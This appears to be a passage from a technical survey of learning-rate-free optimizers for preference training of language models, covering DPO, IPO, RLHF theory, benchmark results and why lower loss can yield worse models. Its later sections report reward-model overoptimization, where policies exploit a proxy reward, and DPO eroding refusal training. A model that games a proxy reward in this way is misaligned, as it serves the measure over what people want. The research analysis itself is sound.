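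DPO's loss is a convex and smooth function of the margin, as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) notes. It is convex in the weights too if the margin is linear in them, as it is for a log-linear policy, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp⟨w, φ(x, y)⟩ and φ(x, y) is a fixed list of features. The normalizing constant is the same for A and B and cancels, which leaves

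m = ⟨w − w₀, φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)⟩

DPO is then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, so the convex theorems apply in the form that compares against any finite point. The gradient is never longer than β times the longest feature difference in the data, which we can compute before training. Of the two unknowns, only the distance remains, and not knowing it weakens the guarantee only slightly.

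A neural network's margin is not linear in its weights, so fine-tuning the whole network is a non-convex problem, and the guarantee covers only the size of the gradient. Training only the last layer does not, in general, make the margin linear, because a language model computes an answer's probability word by word and normalizes at every word. After the first word where answers A and B differ, the normalizing constants come from different contexts and no longer cancel.

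### Objectives with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite margin to the way DPO and RLHF value preferences. They write both methods as special cases of maximizing the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. Here p is the probability that raters prefer the model's answer to an alternative, τ corresponds to β, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)). Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent then adds as much to Ψ as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent, and reaching certainty adds an infinite amount, which no penalty with a finite weight can offset.

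Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. For a labelled pair the loss becomes

(m − 1/(2τ))²

The model now has a target margin, which is 5 nats when τ = 0.1. Exceeding it raises the loss. If a share p of raters prefers A, the margin that minimizes the average loss is (p − ½)/τ.

| Share preferring A | Best margin under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best margin under IPO, τ = 0.1 |
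|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

In a small test with three possible answers and one label for each pair, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies with the DPO and IPO losses, using Adam for 18,000 steps. At every τ they tried, DPO learned to always give the answer that had won its comparisons, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. The result confirms the argument in this simple setting, but the test involved no language model.

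For a log-linear policy, IPO is a least-squares problem, so it is convex and always has a minimizer at a finite distance. Unlike DPO's loss, however, its squared loss is not Lipschitz for any G, so methods that need bounded gradients, such as coin betting, would also need a bounded region. GRASP is a more natural match because it has a guarantee for smooth losses.

Unanimous labels are less of a problem for RLHF because the policy trains against a separate reward model. The reward model's loss has the same infinite optimum, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model underfits, and regularization helps keep its rewards finite. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 3 gives an optimal margin of 30 nats. How long and how strongly the reward model is regularized therefore helps determine how far the policy has to move.

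Fisch and colleagues bring this advantage to training on fixed pairs. They first fit a reward model, then train the language model with a squared loss to make βm match the difference in rewards. They tested this on summarization, using preference data in which longer summaries won from 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Versions of the method did better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased for or against longer summaries, and about as well when they were not.

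### Preferred answers that become less likely

A finite margin fixes the ratio between two answers, but many different models have the same ratio. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 40 per cent each, and a third answer, C, the remaining 20 per cent. Consider two possible results of training:

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20% |
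| Model 2 | 1.98% | 0.02% | 98% |

In both models A is 99 times as likely as B, so the margin is 4.6 nats and the DPO loss with β = 0.1 is 0.49, down from 0.69. Model 2 has almost stopped giving the answer that people preferred, and the loss does not penalize this.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. This was sometimes harmless. For example, when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely. However, when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the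 words whose probability rose most.

This effect comes from how a language model scores words. It multiplies each word's vector with a hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. When the model is trained to favour "No" over "Never", the gradient step moves the hidden state along the difference between those two words' vectors. Whatever the vectors share cancels out, and the words that gain most are those whose vectors align best with the difference. The more alike the two answers are, the less the difference aligns with the preferred answer's vector.

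This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose answers were least similar, by a measure based on the models' hidden states, prevented the drop.

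IPO does not solve this problem. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with it too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from its value under the reference model.

Even when a preference loss is convex, minimizing it can leave a worse model. Fisch and colleagues analyse DPO for a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently and is log-linear. With a vocabulary of four equally likely words, "yes", "no", "I" and "agree", training the model to prefer "yes I agree" to "no I agree" changes only the weights of "yes" and "no", by equal and opposite amounts. When the margin reaches 6 nats, the probability of "yes I agree" has fallen from 1.6 to 0.2 per cent, and that of "yes yes yes" has risen to 75 per cent. The loss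 is convex and its gradients are exact and bounded, so a parameter-free method would provably drive the loss towards zero. Doing so would also drive the probability of "yes I agree" towards zero.

### Data that the model generates itself

The SGD proof also assumes that every noisy gradient is, on average, the gradient of one fixed loss. DPO satisfies this assumption as long as the list of pairs and the reference model stay the same. Reinforcement learning fits it less well. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as a process in which the language model writes answers and a learned reward model scores them. Every update therefore changes the data for the next one. Iterative DPO has a milder version of the problem. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as alternating between generating new preference pairs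 with the current model and training on them, so the loss changes from round to round.

Changing data does not by itself invalidate the theory. If the reward model stays fixed, the average reward minus the KL penalty is still one function of the weights, and fresh answers from the current model give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Adaptive Data* (Che, Dong and Tong, 2024) covers a harder case, in which earlier decisions have lingering effects, such as when a business adjusts its price after every customer while the length of the queue still reflects earlier prices. The gradients are then biased, but SGD keeps its usual 1/√T rates up to logarithmic factors if these effects fade quickly enough, and the user does not need to know how quickly. The language-model case is easier in this respect because answers to separate prompts have no equivalent of the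 queue.

The gradient bias in RLHF comes mainly from shortcuts in the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm, makes several updates on each batch of answers and ignores an answer once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction since the batch was drawn. Suppose a prompt has two answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the model's only weight is the difference between their scores. The model starts by giving each answer half the time. After a few updates, the probability of A is 65 per cent, which is 1.3 times its old value, and that of B is 35 per cent, or 0.7 times its old value. If PPO's limit is a 20 per cent change, its gradient is now zero, while the true gradient of the average reward is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. A rule that estimates distance or progress from PPO's gradients would behave as if the problem were solved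 until the next batch arrives.

Clipping long gradients can bias DPO as well. If one pair in a hundred has a gradient of 200 and the others have a gradient of −1, the average is +1.01. Clipping each pair's gradient to length 1 changes the average to −0.98, so training moves in the opposite direction.

Retraining the reward model changes the objective, and the distance estimates cannot shrink when the new solution is closer to the starting point. In DoG's run on |x − 10|, if a new reward model moves the minimum to 0.5, the estimate stays at 11.63, which is 23 times too high. D-Adaptation's estimate is guaranteed to reach at least 3.7 eventually on the old objective. Once it has, it is more than seven times the new distance and no longer a lower bound. The proof of the bound compares all the gradients with a single solution w⋆, but retraining has moved the solution.

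### What policy-gradient theory offers instead of convexity

The average reward is not a concave function of the weights, even for one prompt. Policy-gradient theory, which studies gradient ascent on the average reward, has a partial substitute in the tabular case, where every answer to every prompt has its own weight. Let J be the average reward for a prompt, and let y⋆ be the answer with the highest reward. The derivative of J with respect to the weight of y⋆ is π(y⋆)(r(y⋆) − J), and therefore

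‖∇J‖ ≥ π(y⋆) (r(y⋆) − J)

This is a form of gradient domination, so no stationary point is a poor solution. Che and colleagues cite several papers on the convergence of policy-gradient methods with exact gradients.

The inequality is weak when π(y⋆) is small. If the model gives the best answer once in a million attempts, the gradient can be about a millionth even though the model is still missing nearly all the possible reward. A search that accepts any point with a small gradient could then return the starting model. The inequality also assumes that each answer has its own weights. In a network, all answers share weights, so an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another.

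Without a KL penalty, the best tabular policy gives all the probability to the highest-reward answer y⋆, which again requires infinite weights. With the penalty and finite rewards, the best log-ratio margin between two answers is their reward difference divided by β. RLHF's second stage can therefore have a finite solution, whereas DPO has none on unanimous pairs. However, its objective is not convex for log-linear policies, and DPO's is.

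### Attempts at learning-rate-free reinforcement learning

In *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Afshar and Pacchiano (2024) choose among learning rates by their results instead of estimating distances. They start ten copies of a PPO agent, with learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0000005. Before each episode, a selection rule determines which copy acts and learns.

The best rules in their experiment balance regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. Each copy has an estimated coefficient d, which sets an assumed bound of d√k on its total regret after k episodes. The rule always picks the copy with the lowest bound. In one version, if a copy's rewards are too low to fit its bound, the rule doubles d and then picks that copy less often. A copy that stays clearly worse than the best gets only about √N of N episodes, or 100 out of 10,000.

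Two rules of this type earned the most reward on a simulated humanoid robot, in tests with three random seeds. A standard bandit rule kept choosing a learning rate that did well early, even after it was no longer the best. Any method that assumes one ideal learning rate for the whole run could fail in the same way.

The user still supplies the list of learning rates, and ten copies of a large language model would need a lot of memory. For alignment, the bigger problem is that the selection depends entirely on reward. In RLHF the reward comes from a learned model, so the rule would favour whichever learning rate raises that proxy most, even if it does so through overoptimization.

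A more theoretical attempt concerns temporal-difference learning, which estimates how much reward to expect from each state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, use a step size that decays exponentially from η₀ to η₀/T over the run:

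ηₜ = η₀ (1/T)^(t/T)

With independent samples, η₀ is (1 − γ)/8, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The user does not need to know ω, a constant that measures how well the data distinguish the features and is hard to estimate. But without ω, the noise term in the error scales as 1/ω² instead of 1/ω, which makes it about 100 times as large when ω = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. For samples from one continuous sequence, a version with a small penalty on the weights also works without ω, but its bound can grow exponentially with the time the sequence takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Li and colleagues suspect that this growth is an artifact of their proof.

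Temporal-difference updates are not the gradient of any fixed loss, but the proof still works. The SGD proof at the start used convexity only to show that the average step leads towards w⋆, and temporal-difference updates with linear features also have this property. So a parameter-free guarantee does not require a fixed loss, as long as the average step leads towards one fixed solution.

RLHF does not meet that condition. PPO usually trains a value estimate beside the language model, and updates of this kind could train it. But Li and colleagues assume that the policy stays fixed while the estimate improves, and in RLHF the policy keeps changing. Their formula also gives a step size of zero for γ = 1, where early and late rewards count equally.

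### Theorems about preference training itself

Theorists have proved guarantees for DPO and RLHF directly, but much of this work is about data. Razin and colleagues say earlier analyses of DPO mostly examine how many preference pairs it needs, under conditions such as sufficient coverage of the possible answers. More recently, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a guarantee for the tabular case that requires the data to cover the answers of one good policy rather than every policy. The guarantee bounds the number of pairs needed but does not address the learning rate.

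A few papers study how fast the optimization converges. *Reward Model Learning Vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves that the error can shrink exponentially for both RLHF and DPO. Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate cannot match this on a preference pair with one label. The loss there shrinks only roughly as 1/t after t steps, because no finite parameters minimize it.

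## How learning-rate-free optimizers perform in practice

Most of the theorems' assumptions don't hold for neural networks, so the practical case for learning-rate-free optimizers rests on experiments. The results depend heavily on how well the baseline's learning rate is tuned. Almost any method compares well with AdamW (Adam with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) at a badly chosen learning rate, but few can beat it when its rate is tuned separately for every task.

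### DoG on fine-tuning tasks

In 2023, Ivgi and colleagues ran a large early test in which they fine-tuned pretrained models on 23 language and image tasks. Their main comparison covered 80 model-task pairs, with five random seeds each. They ran SGD and Adam with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero, and tried a range of peak rates for both.

DoG performed about as well as well-tuned SGD in 79 of the 80 combinations. Even when SGD's learning rate was tuned separately for each combination, its error was rarely more than 5 per cent lower than DoG's (for example, 95.25 per cent accuracy instead of 95). That tuning took five to seven times as much computation as a DoG run. When SGD took fewer steps to keep the tuning within DoG's computing budget, DoG usually performed better. The one failure was with the language model T5-base on CoLA, a test of whether sentences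 are grammatical. DoG behaved erratically there until the researchers made its first step much smaller.

Tuned Adam still tended to beat DoG. Ivgi and colleagues suspect this is because Adam uses momentum and a separate step size for each weight. Their variant L-DoG applies the DoG formula to each layer separately, so a layer's step size depends on how far that layer has moved. L-DoG has no convergence proof, but it closed much of the gap with Adam. In one larger test, fine-tuning the image model CLIP on ImageNet, L-DoG reached 80.1 per cent accuracy. AdamW reached 79.0 per cent with the best of three learning rates, SGD reached 77.5 per cent with the best of five, and DoG reached 77.2 per cent.

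All four figures are for averaged weights. Averaging made almost no difference to SGD and AdamW, but without it DoG's accuracy was only 74.8 per cent. Averaging helped DoG more when the researchers trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. DoG's last weights scored 85.2 per cent there, and its averaged weights scored 96.4. The last weights are noisy because DoG's steps are still fairly long at the end of training, whereas a cosine schedule ends with tiny steps that let the noise die down. DoG therefore replaces the base learning rate but still needs something, such as averaging, to reduce the noise as a schedule would.

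The experiments also support DoG's formula. When Ivgi and colleagues multiplied its steps by a constant, only constants between about 0.5 and 1.5 worked well, and larger ones made training diverge in six of eight cases. SGD and Adam generally need a learning-rate search over several orders of magnitude.

### One configuration for eight tasks

Mishchenko and Defazio tested Prodigy on tasks including image classification, translation, medical imaging and language modelling, and found its accuracy close to that of hand-tuned Adam. This comparison doesn't show whether Prodigy works on a new task without further tuning. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) examined that question with AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly a training algorithm reaches a fixed quality target. They required every optimizer to use the same settings on all eight tasks, which included speech recognition, translation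 and predicting molecular properties.

The first experiments used the learning-rate-free methods with the default values from papers and public code, without a schedule or weight decay. Only one method reached any target, and only on one task. Prodigy's translations scored 0.57 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, compared with 29.6 for AdamW. On one speech task, DoG got 47 per cent of words wrong, compared with 8.5 per cent for AdamW.

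These figures exaggerate the difference, because the AdamW settings came from a search over the same eight tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore ran a similar search for several learning-rate-free methods, drawing 200 random combinations of momentum, weight decay, warmup and other settings for each. They drew the same number for AdamW and NadamW, a version of AdamW with a different form of momentum, but those combinations also included a learning rate. Of the learning-rate-free methods, only Prodigy and Mechanic, which adjusts the scale of another optimizer's steps, reached more than two targets with any single combination, so only these two went through the full procedure.

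A method's final score is higher the more targets it reaches and the faster it reaches them. A method that was the fastest on every task would score 1. The table gives the score of the best configuration for each training horizon. The horizon is the point at which the schedule brings the learning rate down to zero, given as a share of the maximum number of steps.

| Method | Horizon 33% | Horizon 50% | Horizon 66% |
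|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.498 | 0.242 | 0.276 |
| NadamW | 0.369 | 0.452 | 0.480 |
| Prodigy | 0.245 | 0.455 | 0.477 |
| Mechanic | 0.469 | 0.434 | 0.375 |

At their best horizons, the four methods were nearly tied, and calibrated Prodigy had the lowest error on both image classifiers and one of the speech tasks. Prodigy and Mechanic should have had an advantage in the search, because none of their 200 draws could be wasted on a bad learning rate, but Kasimbeg and colleagues could not detect any advantage.

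The horizon mattered far more than the choice between the best methods. Moving it from 66 to 33 per cent halved Prodigy's score, and moving it the other way cut AdamW's by about as much. The researchers had a sensible starting point for the horizon because the benchmark supplied the maximum number of steps for each task, which someone with a new dataset wouldn't know.

### Averaging instead of a schedule

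Schedule-free averaging removes the horizon. In its simplest form, without Adam's rescaling, the method keeps three sets of weights and updates them like this at step t:

- y = 0.1z + 0.9x
- z ← z − η g(y), where g(y) is the gradient at y
- x ← x + (z − x)/t

The newest weights, z, move at the full learning rate, η, throughout the run, and x is their running average. If z keeps jumping between 9.5 and 10.5, x settles near 10. At step 1,000, a new z moves x by only a thousandth of the distance between them, so x becomes steady even though η never falls.

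In the self-tuning category of the open AlgoPerf competition, entries had to work on every task without outside tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry in this category to beat the baseline, training about 8 per cent faster on average. It used the same fixed learning rate for every task.

One entry combined schedule-free averaging with Prodigy, so it needed neither a schedule nor a base learning rate. It competed in the other category, where each entry could try five configurations per task, and earned no valid score on any of the eight main tasks. On one of them, it crashed before the first evaluation. This result reflects one implementation, and a better one might have done well.

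*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. The updated benchmark has nine tasks, now including training a small language model. An improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first among 13 self-tuning entries and reached six of the nine targets. None of the 13 estimates the distance to the solution, so the leaderboard provides no new evidence about DoG, D-Adaptation or Prodigy.

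The runner-up was in effect plain AdamW. It was entered as AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, but its settings phased that average in over 500,000 steps. The runs lasted between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the extra average hardly took effect. A second AdEMAMix entry, which did use the slow average, finished twelfth, so good settings for AdamW helped more here than the new mechanism.

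The same researchers measured how much training speed is lost by using one configuration for every task. They tried 100 random configurations of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. The learning rate was consistently among the two settings that mattered most, and most of the optimizers were also sensitive to momentum. For NadamW, the best learning rates for the two speech-recognition models barely overlapped, and the best single configuration kept 65.5 per cent of the speed that separate tuning for each task would have given. For Muon, an optimizer that balances the update to each weight matrix across directions, the figure was 47 per cent. A method that really set its own learning rate could recover part of this loss, but Prodigy and Mechanic showed no such gain in the calibrated tests.

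### Pretraining language models

Prodigy's best results on language models come from pretraining. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) compared 11 optimizers on models with 124 million to 720 million weights, tuning every method and training about 2,900 models in total. With its scale factor at the default of 1, Prodigy reached a maximum effective learning rate close to AdamW's, so it automatically found roughly the rate that people find through repeated runs.

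On the 124-million-weight model, Prodigy fell behind AdamW in long runs with small batches, and it was sensitive to Adam's two decay constants. With batches 8 times as large, it kept pace with AdamW as training got longer, and with batches 16 times as large, it was among the better methods. It did less well on the 720-million-weight model. Schedule-Free AdamW also scaled poorly to that size, and it worked best with a longer warmup than most of the other optimizers.

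Semenov and colleagues also found that tuning can take less compute than commonly assumed. For most of the optimizers, the best learning rate from a short run was still the best in a run eight times as long. If that holds for larger models, a few short trials can provide much of the benefit of a learning-rate-free method.

*Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* tests a different kind of automatic step size. Sign-SGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every weight by the same amount. Its best step size depends on the curvature of the loss and the initial loss gap Δ, not the distance D. The parameter-free version, ALIAS, estimates the curvature from the change between successive gradients. It can estimate Δ during training or use a known lower bound on the loss, such as zero. The proofs assume a convex loss. With noisy gradients, they guarantee convergence only to a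 neighbourhood of the solution unless the batch size keeps growing.

The researchers trained a language model with 130 million weights. These are the final losses on held-out text for the versions with momentum and weight decay:

| Method | No decay schedule | Cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-SGD, tuned learning rate | 2.968 | 2.923 |
| AdamW, tuned learning rate | not reported | 2.929 |
| Prodigy | 3.003 | 2.930 |
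| ALIAS, Adam-style version | 2.976 | 2.918 |

With a cosine schedule, the best and worst results differ by only 0.012, so another random seed might change the order. The schedule improves each method by 0.045 to 0.073. As on AlgoPerf, these optimizers can match a tuned learning rate, but only with a schedule whose length someone has chosen.

### Low-rank adapters

People who fine-tune large models often train only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

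Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have about 131,000 weights, less than 1 per cent of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at 64 earlier papers on proposed improvements to LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. They then compared nine of these variants with plain LoRA on models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion weights, searching for the best learning rate for each. The methods' best results were within about 1 to 2 percentage points of one another. On the smallest model, the range was 0.84 points.

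The best learning rates differed widely. The LoRA variant PiSSA needed a rate about ten times lower than plain LoRA's on the smallest model, and two other variants needed one about 18 times lower. These three variants start at points where the loss curves more sharply, so they overshoot at smaller step sizes. Comparing methods at one fixed rate can therefore favour whichever method suits that rate.

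Batch size matters too. These are plain LoRA's accuracies on mathematics problems for Gemma-3-1B, a model with a billion weights:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.0011 | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 17.0% |

With a batch size of 16, a learning rate ten times too low loses almost half the accuracy, and one ten times too high loses nearly all of it. The convex bound for SGD worsens equally in both cases. For an automatic method that tunes adapters, overestimating the step size is therefore more harmful than the theory suggests.

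The best learning rate in this study changes with the method and the batch size, which is a good reason to set it automatically. But Lee and colleagues compared LoRA variants, not learning-rate-free optimizers. LoRA also adds a theoretical difficulty. Even if the loss were convex in W, it would generally not be convex in B and A, because the layer multiplies them together, like u and v in the earlier example (uv − 1)².

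### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

LoRA reduces the number of weights to train, but it still computes gradients by backpropagation, which needs memory for the network's intermediate results. Zeroth-order methods avoid this by evaluating the loss twice. They shift all the weights by a small amount τ along a random direction e and use

(f(w + τe) − f(w))/τ · e

in place of the gradient. The user now has two sensitive numbers to set, the step size and τ. If τ is too large, the estimate is biased, and if it is too small, the division magnifies numerical errors.

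Bystrov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-order Parameter-free Optimization for LMO-based Methods*, propose a way to set the step size automatically. A linear minimization oracle (LMO) considers all moves up to a given length and picks the one that most lowers a linear approximation of the loss. Measuring length by the largest change to any one weight gives Sign-SGD, and another measure for matrices gives Muon. The new method estimates curvature by comparing gradient estimates at two neighbouring points, both taken along the same random direction. It can recreate that direction from a random seed, so it needs almost no extra memory.

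Bystrov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Their method matched tuned versions of Sign-SGD, Muon and the adaptive method AdaMM. The experiment is weak support for a general claim about fine-tuning because it covers only one model and one classification task. The convergence proof again assumes convexity.

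### The missing tests on preferences

None of these experiments used DPO, PPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another). The closest are the language fine-tuning tests of DoG and the LoRA study, and both used data with fixed correct answers or example responses. They are some evidence that a learning-rate-free optimizer can work on a pretrained model, but their tasks did not require measuring how far fine-tuning moved the model from its pretrained state.

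Prodigy's success in pretraining near AdamW's learning rate doesn't show that it would settle on a rate as low as preference training seems to need. When Semenov and colleagues varied the learning rate, the lowest value they tried was 0.0001, a hundred times the original DPO default.

ALIAS does well in pretraining but could go wrong in fine-tuning. In the earlier example with one label, β = 0.1 and the margin as the only weight, ALIAS can use log 2 for Δ. After a tiny first move, its basic version with exact gradients takes a step of about 17 nats. The steps then shrink to about 11 nats and stay there, because the gradient keeps the same sign even as it becomes tiny, and the curvature estimate stops growing. After 100 steps the margin is above 1,000 nats, compared with 51 for DoG. In a real run, the margin would stop growing when the learning-rate schedule ended, so the choice of schedule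 would determine the final margin.

In DPO experiments, researchers still tune the learning rate by hand. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for example, varied both the learning rate and β in DPO runs that used AdamW, a cosine schedule and one pass through the data. A search over five learning rates and four values of β takes 20 runs, and an optimizer that set its own learning rate would reduce that to four. To find out whether those four runs are as good, someone would have to train the same model on the same pairs with Prodigy and with tuned AdamW, then compare answer quality and KL divergence from the reference model at each β.

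## Why a well-minimized loss can give a worse model

All the theorems so far are about the training loss or its gradient. They compare an automatic method with an optimizer whose learning rate was tuned to minimize that same loss. People who tune preference training by hand usually want the finished model to give good answers, and the settings that achieve this often differ from the ones that minimize the loss.

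### A grid of DPO runs

The most thorough comparison is the October 2026 study by Mahadik and colleagues. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, using AdamW for one pass through about 259,000 preference pairs. At every size they tried learning rates of 1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the grid at each size to cover promising learning rates, for a total of 70 settings.

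They scored every finished model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which another language model judges open-ended answers. The other seven are static benchmarks, which have fixed correct answers or checkable rules and cover areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions.

One chat benchmark uses Elo ratings, where the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. At 4B, the best setting scored about 295 points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5 per cent of comparisons against it. The whole gain from DPO over the starting checkpoint was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3 per cent. With the worst choices of learning rate and β, preference training left the model rated below that checkpoint.

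Suppose someone had chosen the setting with the lowest DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. Since each run used every training pair only once, this validation loss is close to what the optimizer was minimizing. Mahadik and colleagues measured how far such a choice falls short of the best setting, then divided that shortfall by the gap between the best and worst settings. The result, called normalized regret, is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst.

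| Benchmarks | Mean regret of the lowest-loss setting | Rank correlation between low loss and high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chat | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| All eleven | 0.53 | 0.14 |

At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst of all on the chat benchmarks.

Part of this could be an artefact, because DPO losses at different values of β are not comparable. If a model has a margin of 20 nats on a pair, its loss on that pair is 0.60 when β is 0.01 but 0.37 when β is 0.04. Parameter-free theorems also take β as given, so the fairer test compares learning rates at the same β. Mahadik and colleagues also ran this test, and the correlations between low loss and the overall score were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures are rough because each comparison involved only a few learning rates, but they give no reason to trust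 the loss across model sizes. Training accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model favours the preferred answer, ranked learning rates almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes and poorly at the others.

The best learning rate at both 8B and 14B also differed by benchmark type, at 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the static benchmarks. An optimizer that chooses one learning rate cannot choose the best one for both, and the loss does not show which type the user cares about.

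The study used one random seed per setting, and several of the winning settings were at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it. Most of the evidence comes from one model family, although three Llama models showed a similar split between chat and static scores. Two of the language models used as chat judges ranked the settings in nearly the same order from 1.7B upwards, with correlations of at least 0.90, but disagreed at 0.6B. They could also share biases that people don't have.

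Some of the study's own evidence supports using the validation loss to choose settings. In preliminary runs, which started from differently trained checkpoints, a search algorithm tried 20 settings per model size, drawn from a different range, to minimize the validation loss. The lowest-loss setting had a mean regret of only 0.16 on the static benchmarks and was the best at 4B and 14B. On the chat benchmarks, its mean regret was 0.39, and at 1.7B it ranked 16th out of 18. The validation loss can therefore be a useful guide for some purposes, but a user would need to check the downstream scores to know when.

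Mahadik and colleagues also give a reason to set the learning rate automatically. When they repeated the nine shared settings on a second preference dataset, the best setting for one dataset was the worst for the other at both the 8B and 14B model sizes. Copying settings from another project is therefore risky. Short trials are one alternative, because after about 30 per cent of training the ranking of the settings already correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. They take more compute than a single run, but the user can judge them by any score, whereas a learning-rate-free optimizer adapts only to the loss and its gradients.

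### Lower loss without more wins

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a formal reason for the mismatch. The DPO loss can fall without a rise in the model's win rate, which is how often people prefer its answers to another model's.

In the earlier example with three possible answers, two models had the same DPO loss, but one gave the preferred answer, A, 79.2 per cent of the time, and the other gave C, which nobody had compared, 98 per cent of the time. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C. Counting ties as half a win, the first model beats the reference 66 per cent of the time and the second only 11 per cent. Their win rates can differ despite the equal loss because the loss depends on the relative probabilities of answers in the dataset, while the win rate depends on the answers the model writes.

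This could explain why practitioners often stop DPO after one pass, long before any sign of overfitting, and why some choose checkpoints by win rate.

Validation loss can also rise while the model is still getting better at its task. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised training on records of an agent completing tasks. The validation loss reached its minimum near step 600 and then rose, but two of three runs scored best on the tasks at step 1,396. The paper fully evaluated only four checkpoints per run, so the exact peak is uncertain, but stopping at the lowest loss would have been too early.

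### Overoptimization

When the loss or reward is a proxy for what people want, quality often rises at first and then falls while the proxy keeps improving. This is called overoptimization. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

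They used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how much the proxy helps at first, and b how quickly it becomes misleading. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at d = a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, and be gone at d = 5, a divergence of 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the decline.

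Random errors in the proxy alone would not cause a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer whose proxy score is 2 above average then has an expected gold score 1 above average, so harder optimization still helps, but only half as much as the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

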